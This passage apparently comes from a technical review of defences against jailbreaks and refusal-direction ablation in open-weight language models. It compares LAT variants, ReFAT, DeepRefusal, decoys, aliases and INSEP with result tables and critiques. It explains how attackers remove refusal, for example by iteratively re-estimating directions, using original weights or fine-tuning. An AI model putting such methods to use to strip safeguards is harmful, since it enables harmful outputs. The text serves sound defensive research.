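The table shows success rates on 100 requests to Llama-3 8B. "Best-of-N" repeats a request with random changes, and "inpainting" uses prompts generated by a diffusion model. "Any attack" counts a request as broken if at least one method succeeds, including repeated sampling of the plain request. "XSTest" measures how often the model complies on a benchmark designed to expose exaggerated refusal.

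| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Embedding-level | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Targeted LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| Mixed word and embedding attacks | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
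| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

LAT resisted GCG, PAIR and random changes but failed almost completely against inpainting. Training on diffusion prompts without embedding attacks resisted inpainting but was weak against the others. Only the combination, DAT, resisted both kinds of attack. On Qwen2.5 14B, the "any attack" rate was 18% with DAT and 93% with embedding-level training.

Training on more prompts improved protection, provided the prompts were effective. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of sampled prompts per request from 1 to 16, the success rate of inpainting fell from 54% to 22%. But training on the 16 least effective samples protected less well than training on a single effective one.

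However, the largest improvement is on an attack that resembles the training data. A diffusion model generated both the training prompts and the inpainting attacks, although the test requests came from a different benchmark. Past-tense and translated requests motivated the method, but the main comparison includes neither. DAT closes part of the gap, but the table does not show how far the benefit extends to other kinds of rewriting.

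Adversarial training seems to make models refuse many harmless requests that only sound dangerous, while having little effect on plainly harmless ones. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their Llama-3 model answered 99.8% of harmless requests. But when Hu and colleagues used XSTest, which consists of harmless requests that sound dangerous, LAT lowered compliance from 66.0% to 44.4%, and compliance fell about as much in the other adversarially trained models. The circuit-breaker model kept its score, but its training data included XSTest.

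Hu and colleagues also prove that if the loss never exceeds M in absolute value and the diffusion model's prompts differ from real ones by at most ε in total variation (a distance between distributions that runs from 0 to 1), then the robust risk on generated prompts is within 2Mε of R_pop. Both risks lie between −M and M, so they always differ by at most 2M, and the bound is nearly trivial when ε is close to 1. ε could well be large for distributions over whole prompts.

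### Many shifts at once

Targeted LAT always pushes the model towards a prepared harmful reply, and most such replies comply in the same plain style. Chen, Wang and colleagues argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026) that this leaves the model unprepared for jailbreaks that lead to role-play, code or other languages. Their adversary has no target reply and instead searches for a set of K shifts that each change the model's behaviour in a different way.

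The adversary adds each unit vector v_k to the activations at an early layer and measures the resulting change at a later one. Averaging this change over a batch of harmful prompts gives a vector c_k. The K averages form the columns of a matrix C, and the adversary maximises its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values:

max over v₁, …, v_K of ‖C‖*, where C = [c₁, …, c_K]

The nuclear norm is higher when the shifts are strong, act consistently across prompts, and produce changes in different directions. Stronger shifts make the columns longer. Consistency matters because each column is an average over prompts, so changes that point different ways cancel. To see the effect of direction, suppose two shifts each produce an average change of length 3. If both changes are (3, 0), the nuclear norm is 3√2, or about 4.2. If they are (3, 0) and (0, 3), it is 6. With 64 columns of equal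 length, the norm is eight times as high when the columns are perpendicular to each other as when they are identical.

This objective can produce harmful replies without referring to harm, because the model starts by refusing harmful prompts and a large, consistent change often moves it away from refusal. In one run, random perpendicular shifts produced harmful replies 17% of the time, and nine optimisation steps raised this to 67%. The harmful replies also became more varied in meaning, even though the changes in the later layer were spread over fewer directions at the end than at the start, so variety in the activations alone is a poor guide to variety in behaviour.

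Chen and colleagues then train the model to refuse under all the shifts, while a KL loss keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores for four of their seven attacks, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. These scores measure how harmful the replies were, so they are not success rates. TAP uses another language model to search through a tree of rewritten requests. The over-refusal figures are for harmless borderline requests.

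| Model | Training | GCG | TAP | Translation | Code-style | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 49.9 | 34.3 | 15.8 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
| | Targeted LAT | 6.9 | 17.7 | 6.4 | 19.9 | 21.5% |
| | DAT | 4.0 | 12.7 | 6.0 | 19.4 | 15.4% |
| | Target-free LAT | 1.3 | 11.6 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 12.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | None | 29.8 | 21.2 | 10.0 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
| | Targeted LAT | 4.5 | 7.8 | 4.2 | 19.2 | 38.4% |
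| | DAT | 3.3 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 19.0 | 27.4% |
| | Target-free LAT | 2.2 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 8.3 | 19.5% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 63.3 | 65.5 | 34.5 | 25.9 | 1.2% |
| | Targeted LAT | 9.7 | 19.3 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 4.7% |
| | DAT | 7.9 | 14.1 | 9.9 | 21.4 | 3.3% |
| | Target-free LAT | 3.2 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 8.9 | 4.2% |

The methods differ most clearly on the code-style attack. Targeted LAT, DAT and the two defences that train against removal of the refusal direction, ReFAT and DeepRefusal, barely reduced the attack's score on any model, while target-free LAT cut it by about two thirds. *HARC* found that a similar attack suppressed both the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal in Llama-3.1 8B, which may explain the weak results. A model trained to withstand one kind of shift may have little of either signal left to act on.

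In these tests, DAT also did barely better than targeted LAT on translated requests, one of the failures it was meant to fix. A rival team implemented this version of DAT, so the results may understate how well the method works.

Over-refusal remained well above the original level on all three models. It was lower under target-free LAT than under targeted LAT, but some of that advantage may come from the training data, because Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 borderline prompts from the benchmark they used to measure over-refusal, although they evaluated on different prompts. Scores on general tests changed little. On Qwen, average accuracy fell from 79.4% to 76.8% under target-free LAT and to 75.1% under targeted LAT.

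Chen and colleagues trained 512 shifts and compared the full set with the 64 most dissimilar ones to find out why the method works. The 64 protected Qwen just as well as the full set did, and both did much better than a single targeted shift. They conclude that variety matters more than number. The experiment shows that 64 well-chosen shifts are enough, but it does not show that their variety was the reason, because it did not include a comparison set of 64 random or similar shifts. In a separate test, most of the improvement from adding shifts came from the first 64, so 64 random shifts might also have done well.

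The method is fast because it builds all the shifts together. Chen and colleagues report 0.012 seconds per shift, compared with 0.85 seconds for targeted LAT. Their count of passes through the model overstates the saving, because each of their passes processes K shifts in parallel and needs about K times the memory.

### What happens to the refusal direction

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested whether LAT spreads refusal over many directions, so that deleting one would no longer matter. They compared three versions of Llama-2 7B: the ordinary chat model, one with embedding-level adversarial training and one with untargeted LAT. They paired 100 harmful instructions with 100 harmless ones, took the difference in activations for each pair, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account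 for most of the differences.

| Version | Strongest direction | Second direction | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
| Embedding-level training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 74% |

LAT concentrated the differences, mostly by roughly quadrupling the second direction's share, so the new structure looks more like a plane than a line. The stable rank that Labunets uses to measure concentration depends only on the strongest direction's share, so it barely changes, from 2.0 (1/0.494) for the chat model to 1.9 (1/0.54) after LAT.

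Abbas and colleagues then ablated refusal directions estimated from the different versions and counted how many of 520 harmful requests each version still refused.

| Version under attack | Its own direction | Chat model's direction | LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding-level training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

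They conclude that LAT makes a model more resistant to directions taken from other models but more vulnerable to its own. The comparison with the chat model is weak, because the difference between refusal rates of 16.9% and 20.4% could be due to chance. The model with embedding-level training does far better, refusing 38.1% of the time when the attacker uses its own direction, but the LAT model's direction lowers that to 13.7%.

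The table shows a different result when each version is ablated with the direction that damages it most. The chat model then refuses 10.8% of requests, the embedding-trained model 13.7% and the LAT model 16.9%. LAT made the model slightly more resistant to ablation, but it also produced the most effective direction for ablating all three versions. An attacker with access to related models can use whichever direction works best, so a defence that only worsens the estimate from the defended model's own activations protects less than it seems to.

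The toy example suggests why LAT protects so little against ablation. Training against shifts of length ε rewards a large gap between the refusal reading and the threshold. Raising the reading from 1.8 to 10 makes the model immune to every shift shorter than 8.5, and the whole increase can lie along a single direction. Ablation removes a reading of 10 as completely as one of 1.8, so the model can become much more robust to the training adversary without becoming any harder to abliterate.

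These results come from one small model, trained with untargeted LAT at a single depth. Targeted or target-free LAT might affect refusal differently. Replies were also counted only as refusals or non-refusals, so the results don't show whether the non-refusals were harmful or even coherent.

### Matching activations across rewordings

Activation consistency training has a similar aim to LAT but uses real jailbreak prompts instead of an adversary in activation space. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, a May paper, apply it to Qwen3 and other models that reason before they answer. Each training example pairs a plain harmful request with a rewritten version that gets past the original model. Training minimises

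Σ ‖h_new(rewritten) − h_original(plain)‖²

over all layers, at the few template tokens that both prompts share just before the reply begins. The rewritten request should then leave the model in the state that the plain request used to produce. If the original model refused the plain request, the new one should refuse the rewriting. A similar loss on harmless prompts keeps their activations where they were.

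Shah and colleagues compared this with output consistency training, which teaches the model to reproduce the reasoning and reply it originally gave to the plain request. They tested both methods against an adaptive attacker, a language model they trained by reinforcement learning against each defended model. They counted a request as broken if any of 40 attempts succeeded.

| Model | No defence | Output consistency | Activation consistency | MMLU before | MMLU after activation consistency |
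|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | 80.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | 60.9% | 57.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% | 75.9% | 70.1% |

Activation consistency was at least as robust as output consistency on every model, but it lowered MMLU scores by 3 to 8 points, a larger drop than output consistency caused. MMLU also gives little information about over-refusal. The method was less successful against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document the model is processing. Adaptive attackers still succeeded on 37% to 96% of those tests, depending on the model.

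In a further experiment, the researchers replaced each defended model's reasoning with reasoning from the undefended model that already included a decision to comply. Models with activation consistency training still refused at least 98% of the jailbreaks, while most of those with output consistency training often followed the inserted reasoning. This suggests that the decision to refuse forms before the reasoning starts, at the tokens where the training matched the activations.

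That decision again looks roughly linear. Shah and colleagues averaged the difference between the defended and original models' activations at those tokens and used the average as a direction. In Qwen3 8B, adding it to the original model made the model refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the defended model made most of them work again. Adding it at moderate strengths caused almost no refusals of harmless prompts, but at the highest strength the model refused about 21% of them. Both effects on jailbreaks also appeared in Qwen3 1.7B, but they were only partial in the other three models.

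Computing this direction requires the original model's weights, and anyone who has those could attack the original model instead. The result is more useful as evidence about how the defence works. A defence can withstand a trained attacker that chooses words and still depend on one direction that an attacker with access to activations could remove. Shah and colleagues did not test attacks that use the defended model's gradients.

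### Why the training gives no certificate

If refusal depended on a single linear score, the margin certificate would cover every shift of length ε once training had pushed a prompt's margin above ε. With many nonlinear layers after the shift, the adversary can only search, and the loss it finds is a lower bound on the worst one:

L(g(f(x) + δ_found), y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

Training lowers the left side, while a certificate would need an upper limit on the right.

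Even an exact search would cover only shifts of up to ε around the training prompts, at the chosen depths and tokens. A jailbreak that rewrites the whole request may move the activations much further. Hu and colleagues limited the number of search steps but not the size of the shifts, so their method defines no radius for a certificate to cover. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all these methods, including their own, explore local straight-line shifts, while real jailbreaks probably follow more complicated curved patterns. Adding directions tests more of the neighbourhood, but still only a finite sample of it.

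Fu and Wang give some theory for why training on embeddings helps against changed words. They study a simplified transformer, without the usual nonlinearities, that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. They prove an upper bound on its average loss under attack, and this bound falls as the training radius grows if the embedding table's singular values stay the same. This supports the general idea, but the bound contains unspecified constants and a term that does not shrink. It also limits only the average loss, so it cannot rule out failure on any particular prompt.

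Randomised smoothing shows what a certificate for activation shifts would require. Activations, unlike words, permit the Gaussian noise of its original form, which, as Cheng and colleagues explain, yields a radius that one can calculate. If a model refuses with probability p when noise of standard deviation σ disturbs each coordinate, then the majority decision is safe against every shift shorter than

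σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. For p = 0.99 the radius is 2.33σ. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, however, the noise itself has a length of about 64σ. The model would have to stay reliable under disturbances some 27 times as long as the shifts that the certificate covers, and someone would have to run it many times on each prompt. LAT might make a model easier to certify in this way, but the certificate would come from the noisy runs and their statistics.

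Some guarantees avoid these demands by making assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM defends a model by randomly altering characters in several copies of a prompt, and its certificate assumes that an adversarial prompt always fails once a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that the success rate of GCG and PAIR prompts declines gradually as more characters change, and replaced that assumption with a probability estimated from such attacks. The revised guarantee is more realistic, but it applies only to future attacks at least as fragile as the ones measured.

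## Defences built around the refusal direction

Latent adversarial training uses most of its compute to search for a harmful shift in the model's activations. Directional ablation supplies such a shift without a search, so several teams have trained models to keep refusing while the refusal direction is ablated. Other teams try to stop attackers from estimating the direction, without changing the refusal behaviour. These defences mostly protect open-weight models, and each works only if the attacker does not take certain steps.

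### Training refusal to survive ablation

ReFAT, the method of Yu and colleagues, fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. For a random share p of those requests, it removes the refusal direction from the activations while the model reads the prompt. If H stands for the ordinary activations, H⁻ for the same activations without the refusal direction, and y for the refusal, the loss on a harmful request is on average

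−p log P(y | H⁻) − (1 − p) log P(y | H)

A second loss, computed without ablation, trains the model to answer harmless requests. Because training keeps changing the activations, ReFAT re-estimates the refusal direction every few steps. A ReFAT training step takes about 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 11 of each for LAT.

Yu and colleagues justify the shortcut by arguing that ablation approximates the worst shift an adversary could find. They defined a safety score that compares the probabilities of a refusal and a compliant reply. Then, for each harmful request a model refused, they ranked the refusal direction against 99 random vectors of the same length by their effect on the score. Refusal directions from the last few layers were near the top.

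Beating 99 random vectors is an easy test to pass. In 4,096 dimensions, the best of 99 random vectors typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with the worst direction. If small shifts have roughly linear effects, any direction with a noticeably higher cosine would beat them all. The printed formulas also add the refusal direction instead of subtracting it, and define a score that falls as refusal becomes more likely. If the formulas are taken literally, the test shows only that adding the refusal direction promotes refusal. These may be notation errors, but a comparison with shifts found by gradient search would have been more convincing.

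The training results do not depend on this argument. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests when Yu and colleagues ablated its refusal direction.

| Model | Original | Refusal training | Embedding-level training | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 36.5% | 45.0% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 67.2% | not tested | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 64.4% | not tested | 18.8% |

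ReFAT was also the best defence against PAIR on all three models. On Mistral, for example, it cut PAIR's success rate from 69.7% to 21.8%. Against GCG on Llama-3, it did slightly worse than embedding-level training and LAT. MMLU scores changed by less than a point. Under ablation, the trained Llama-3 often still opened its reply in the chatty tone that normally leads to compliance, but then refused. To address the successful attacks in Italian and slang, Yu and colleagues recommend estimating the direction from more varied prompts.

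ReFAT relies on the attacker ablating something close to the direction used in training. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, tested this reliance on a publicly released ReFAT version of Llama-3 8B. Ordinary ablation succeeded on 4.4% of requests. An automated tool that tries many versions of the weight edit succeeded on 85.3% with its best version, close to the 88.7% it achieved on the undefended model. This ReFAT model also answered only 60.4% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest, while the model that Yu and colleagues trained answered 97.6% in their own test.

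DeepRefusal, from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, ablates at random places. It estimates one refusal direction before training and keeps it fixed. During training, the activation h at layer l and token t becomes

h′ = h − Q_l M_lt r̂(r̂ᵀh)

Q_l and M_lt are each randomly set to 0 or 1, which determines the layers and tokens where the direction is removed. The model has to produce a refusal from what remains. Some training examples also start the reply with harmful text and require the model to switch to a refusal, which prepares it for prefilling attacks. The table gives attack success rates before and after training.

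| Model | Ablation | Prefilling | CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 92.5% → 0.2% | 86.8% → 0.4% | 87.1% → 0.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | 90.4% → 36.9% | 30.1% → 0.0% | 49.0% → 0.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 78.9% → 0.0% | 17.5% → 0.0% | 89.6% → 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.8% → 0.0% | 95.8% → 0.2% | 86.5% → 73.5% |

The ablation figures for Mistral use a direction from a version with ordinary refusal training. DeepRefusal remained clearly vulnerable to ablation on Llama-2 and to CodeAttack on Mistral. Its near-zero CodeAttack results on the other models are hard to reconcile with later tests by Chen and colleagues, in which it barely reduced the score of a similar attack. With DeepRefusal, the success rate of translated jailbreaks, a known weakness of ReFAT, fell from 20–29% to below 1% on Llama-3 in five languages.

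More frequent ablation during training made the model more robust but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. When Llama-3 was trained without ablation, the ablation attack succeeded 77.7% of the time and the model refused 20.0% of harmless requests. The recommended frequency changed these rates to 3.3% and 28.5% in this experiment, and constant ablation changed them to 0.0% and 49.5%. The recommended version's MT-Bench score also fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10.

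When Xie and colleagues re-estimated the direction during training, as ReFAT does, ablation still succeeded on 75.8% of requests. They found the re-estimated directions unstable, and it is unclear why the same idea worked for Yu and colleagues. DeepRefusal withstood ablation of directions that Xie and colleagues built in other ways, including with two of Wollschläger and colleagues' methods, with attack success rates of at most 1.3%. These attacks ablate a given direction and don't search repeatedly for a better edit, which is an important gap because ReFAT collapsed under such a search.

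### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, changed the wording of refusals without modifying activations during training. Like Labunets, they suspected that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the refusal signal along one direction. They fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful requests, each paired with a reply that gives a neutral overview of the topic, refuses, and then explains the ethical reason. They also included 5,711 examples of ordinary helpful replies.

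| Model | Refusal after abliteration, original | Refusal after abliteration, retrained | Coherent replies after abliteration, retrained | MMLU of retrained model, before → after abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 89.1% | 46.4% → 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 98.7% | 65.0% → 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 59.6% → 54.4% |

Abliteration reduced refusal only slightly in the retrained models, and it lowered the MMLU scores of two of them by about five points. The original models' scores fell by at most 1.6 points.

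However, the test may overstate how well the defence works. The judge sorted replies into safe and unsafe, so a reply that gave the harmless overview and then stopped could count as a refusal. The attack also estimated its directions from tokens before the reply. A retrained model begins with the overview whether or not it is about to refuse, so much of the refusal signal may form later. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not try measuring activations where the overview ends. If the refusal signal is concentrated there, an attack that used those activations might defeat the defence.

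The proposed explanation is that longer refusals keep harmful and harmless prompts apart in the final activations. After abliteration, the distance between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt fell by 38% in the original Qwen2.5 1.5B and by 13% in the retrained one. But distance alone does not explain which model refuses more. In Llama-2 after abliteration, the original model had a larger distance than the retrained one (83 versus 61), yet it refused 21% of requests while the retrained model refused 93%.

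### Hiding the refusal signal behind aliases

A defender can also leave the refusal mechanism working and make the attacker's difference-in-means estimate miss the refusal direction. The estimate has to be badly wrong, because ablating even a fairly rough one removes most of the refusal signal.

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, rewrites the signal in a private code. This is AMRA, one of the defences that Brugere and colleagues tested. For a matrix W that writes to the residual stream, let the rows of R be the main directions that separate harmful from harmless outputs, and let the rows of A be random vectors, the aliases. The edit is

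W′ = W + (A − R)ᵀRW

It removes the part of W's output along each refusal direction and adds a corresponding amount along the alias. If the refusal direction is (1, 0) and the alias is (0, 0.5), an output of (4, 1) becomes (0, 3). Later layers would process the changed output incorrectly, so Truong also corrects the matrices that read the stream until their outputs roughly match those of the original model.

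Truong scores refusal on a scale where higher numbers mean stronger refusal. On Gemma 2 9B, ablation lowered the undefended model's score from 7.1 to −16.0, while the defended model scored −1.3 after ablation. On Llama-3 8B, the scores after ablation were 5.7 without the defence and 7.8 with it. The undefended Llama's score stayed so far above zero that the attack may have been too weak to test the defence. The defence did little harm to Llama's performance, but it lowered Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics from 56.2% to 33.6%.

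Aliases have a theoretical weakness because the edit is linear. It moves the difference between harmful and harmless prompts without eliminating it, so an attacker who recomputes the difference-in-means can find it along the alias. Truong re-estimated the direction after the edit, so the remaining protection may come from using different aliases in many matrices. Muhamed and colleagues found that other linear disguises failed once the attacker re-estimated the direction. For example, ablation still succeeded on 68% of requests after a rotation of the refusal direction. Truong tested only one kind of attack, and acknowledges that a nonlinear probe or an iterative search might get around the aliases.

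The whole approach also assumes that nobody outside has the original weights. Anyone who does can ablate the unprotected model, as Truong points out.

*Bait-and-Recover* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds one component that distorts the activations at the layer where the attacker is expected to measure them, and another that restores them at the next layer. An automated search, limited to edits that only slightly changed the models' other behaviour, could reduce average refusal across four models to 16.25% without the defence, but only to 71.75% with it. The defence is designed for an attacker who relies on the distorted layer. Gao and colleagues identify attacks that use globally estimated directions as the main remaining weakness.

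### Decoy directions

Muhamed and colleagues add a nonlinear decoy. They take a few MLP neurons that contribute little to the model and make them respond to the refusal reading a = r̂ᵀx. Each neuron then writes

s·βa²σ(βa)·u

into the residual stream. Here u is a decoy direction perpendicular to r̂, s and β are positive constants, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For a large positive reading, doubling a roughly quadruples the decoy, while a negative reading produces almost none. Harmful prompts therefore move a long way along u and harmless ones hardly move, so the difference-in-means points mostly along u. The attacker ablates the decoy and, if all goes well, the model still refuses.

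With random decoy directions, ablating the refusal direction in Llama-3 8B still succeeded on 72.3% of requests, so Muhamed and colleagues tune the decoys by gradient descent, with the rest of the model frozen. At each step they estimate the refusal direction from the defended model, ablate it as an attacker would, and adjust the decoys to reduce the damage. Other losses preserve refusals and ordinary answers. One run takes about two minutes on one GPU.

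The theory behind the method limits how much the attacker's direction can overlap with the real one. If harmful and harmless averages differ by 1 along the refusal direction and by 10 along the decoy, the attacker's estimate has a cosine of 1/√101, or about 0.1, with the refusal direction. For an attacker who ablates the k strongest directions in a collection C of harmful–harmless differences, the theorem states that

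overlap ≤ ‖Π C‖ / σₖ(C)

Π keeps only the refusal part of the differences, and the numerator measures its strength. σₖ(C) is the strength of the k-th strongest direction, so a small overlap requires k strong decoys. With a fixed total budget B, the weakest of k decoys can have strength at most B/√k, so preparing for four ablated directions instead of one halves the strength available for each decoy.

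The experiments show the same trade-off. When Muhamed and colleagues increased the number of separately triggered groups of decoys from one to four, the success rate of ablating one direction rose from 10% to 27%, while the success rate of ablating 16 directions fell from 5% to 2%. These rates vary with the setup. In another test of decoys with a single trigger, ablating 16 directions succeeded 39% of the time.

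Ablation can remove the refusal signal even when the attacker's direction overlaps only slightly with the refusal direction. In the example with differences of 1 and 10, if the harmless average is at the origin, the average harmful activation is (1, 10). This lies exactly along the attacker's direction, so ablation removes all of it, including the refusal part. The decoy helps only if a later layer writes a new refusal signal after ablation has removed the decoy. The activation at that layer is then (1, 0), and ablating a direction that still points mostly at the decoy leaves 99% of the refusal signal. This may be why, in models where a few layers control refusal, the decoys worked best upstream of those layers.

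On Llama-3 8B, a version with one decoy neuron per edited layer reduced the success rate of standard ablation from 85.1% to 1.8%, and that of the automated weight edit from 88.7% to 18%. Standard ablation also succeeded less than 10% of the time on five other model families. Against prompt-based attacks, the decoys reduced GCG's success rate from 27.7% to 1.7%, but PAIR's only from 55.1% to 37.5%.

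An adaptive attacker does far better by estimating a direction, ablating it, estimating another while the first ablation is active, and continuing for up to eight rounds, which removes decoys along the way. The worst success rate was 65%, against a version with eight groups of decoys designed to withstand several ablations. The attack also succeeded 58% of the time against the strongest trained defence in the same test, so repeated estimation is a problem for other defences as well as decoys.

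Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker has no copy of the model from before the edit, but the originals of the models they tested are public. They suggest that hosting platforms could harden models before redistributing them, but this helps only if no unhardened copy is in circulation. An attacker with the original could attack it directly, or compare its weights with those of the edited model to find the edited neurons. The original can also provide a more effective direction to ablate. When Xie and colleagues tested Llama-3 8B defended with circuit breakers, ablating a direction in the defended model succeeded on 1.2% of requests if the direction came from that model and 48.0% if it came from the original.

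### Removing the signal being estimated

INSEP, the defence from Brugere and colleagues, tries to leave the attacker with nothing to estimate. It measures how well the difference-in-means direction separates harmful from harmless prompts. If p = r̂ᵀh is a prompt's reading along that direction, the separability ratio is

d = (mean harmful p − mean harmless p)² / (variance of harmful p + variance of harmless p)

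If the two groups average 10 and 4 and each has a variance of 1, d is 36/2, or 18. Shrinking all the activations does not change d, so the model can lower it only by bringing the averages together or spreading out the readings within each group.

One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of harmful prompts and a batch of harmless ones.
2. Select the prompts from each batch that are easiest to separate, after correcting for the natural spread of the activations.
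3. Estimate r̂ from the selected prompts and update a small set of added weights to lower d, with the option of concentrating on the layers where it is highest.
4. In the same update, train the model to keep its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests, and to refuse even after a compliant opening.

The last step prevents the model from lowering d by losing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests altogether. The model must still refuse the right requests even though the two groups overlap along r̂, so something else in the activations must carry the distinction. This could be a different direction, or a nonlinear pattern such as harmful prompts lying on both sides of the harmless ones. INSEP cannot remove linear separability from the whole model, though, because the distinction has to become linear again near the output, where the model scores its next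 word.

A low ratio also does not guarantee a poor estimate. If the variances in the example rise from 1 to 9, d falls from 18 to 2, but the averages are still 6 apart. An attacker with 128 prompts in each group could estimate each average along this direction to within about 0.3. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether INSEP works.

On Qwen2.5 7B, the defence worked well against all five attacks that Brugere and colleagues tried. The table gives average harm scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

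| Attack | Undefended | INSEP |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means ablation | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Affine edit | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Several directions from a self-organising map | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Automated weight edit | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Prefilling | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Over-refusal rose only from 5.1% to 6.4%, and the MMLU score was unchanged. INSEP also had the best average score in a wider benchmark of defences.

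The main untested threat is an attacker who chooses a direction by its effect on the defended model's replies, as Wollschläger and colleagues do with gradient descent. This search can work even if harmful and harmless prompts aren't separable, as long as removing some direction stops refusal, and INSEP's training does not rule out such a direction. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge this gap and also expect attackers to develop nonlinear weight edits. They report that INSEP withstood an attacker whose prompts had no overlap with the training data, but most of their attacks used prompts that largely overlapped with it. An attacker might also succeed by separating harmful and harmless prompts along several axes at once, since INSEP reduces separability along one direction at a time.

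### Fewer dimensions

*The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) traces the problem to the width of the residual stream. Prompts about positive and negative emotions formed separate clusters in the last layer of models with more than 3,000 dimensions, but the clusters overlapped in narrower models. The wider models were also larger overall, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width.

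Their theoretical argument uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels. For linear functions with weights of limited size, N examples and D dimensions, it is at most proportional to

√(D/N)

Teo and colleagues infer from the bound that an effective steering direction should be harder to find in fewer dimensions. The bound does not establish this, because it applies to random labels, and "harmful" and "harmless" are not random. Two groups with a clear gap between them can be perfectly separated in one dimension.

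They tested two ways of reducing dimension. One projects the queries and keys of one attention head in each layer, the vectors that the head compares to decide which tokens to read, onto fewer dimensions. This projection approximately preserves distances, so there is no obvious reason why it should remove a gap between groups, and the residual stream keeps its full width. The other, called Bottleneck, squeezes the residual stream itself through fewer dimensions between two layers:

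x′ = φ(x W_down W_up)

W_down compresses the activation, W_up expands it again, and φ is an activation function. Teo and colleagues fine-tuned the models after each change, then attacked them by shifting the activations against the refusal direction. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model still refused. The two methods have separate controls because they used different training.

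| Model | Original | Control for projection | Projection | Control for Bottleneck | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 3% | 66% | 94% | 55% | 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 41% | 37% | 90% | 0% | 82% |
| Qwen2 7B | 11% | 14% | 89% | 8% | 23% |

The controls show that fine-tuning alone does not account for the improvement. But with projection, Llama-2 could no longer handle many database queries, dialogue summaries and mathematics problems. Bottleneck preserved these abilities much better in Llama-2 but gave Qwen2 little protection. Shifting activations towards refusal still made the defended models refuse many harmless requests, from 30% for Llama-2 with Bottleneck to 76% for Qwen2 with projection.

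These results assume that the attacker shifts activations along an estimated line. Teo and colleagues suggest that their models may encode safety nonlinearly after the change, and if so, a nonlinear attack could still find that encoding. Both methods also start from public chat models, so an attacker can avoid the extra projection by using the original model.

### Attackers who fine-tune

None of these defences has been shown to withstand fine-tuning on harmful examples. Xie, Muhamed, Brugere and their colleagues explicitly exclude it from the attacks they consider. Fine-tuning does not require an estimate of the refusal direction, because gradient descent changes the weights until harmful replies become likely, wherever the model represents refusal. Hiding or moving the direction therefore gives no particular protection. Arditi and colleagues removed refusal from Llama-3 8B with about ten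 minutes of fine-tuning on one GPU.

Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested both threats on Llama-3.1 8B. Five defences against harmful fine-tuning lowered its success rate, by up to 26%, but remained vulnerable to abliteration. The researchers then developed ART, which abliterates a copy of the model at each training step and minimises

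−log(CE + ε)

CE is the abliterated copy's loss on a harmful reply, and ε is a small constant. Minimising this expression increases CE, so the copy becomes worse at producing the harmful reply. A second loss preserves good replies from the model itself.

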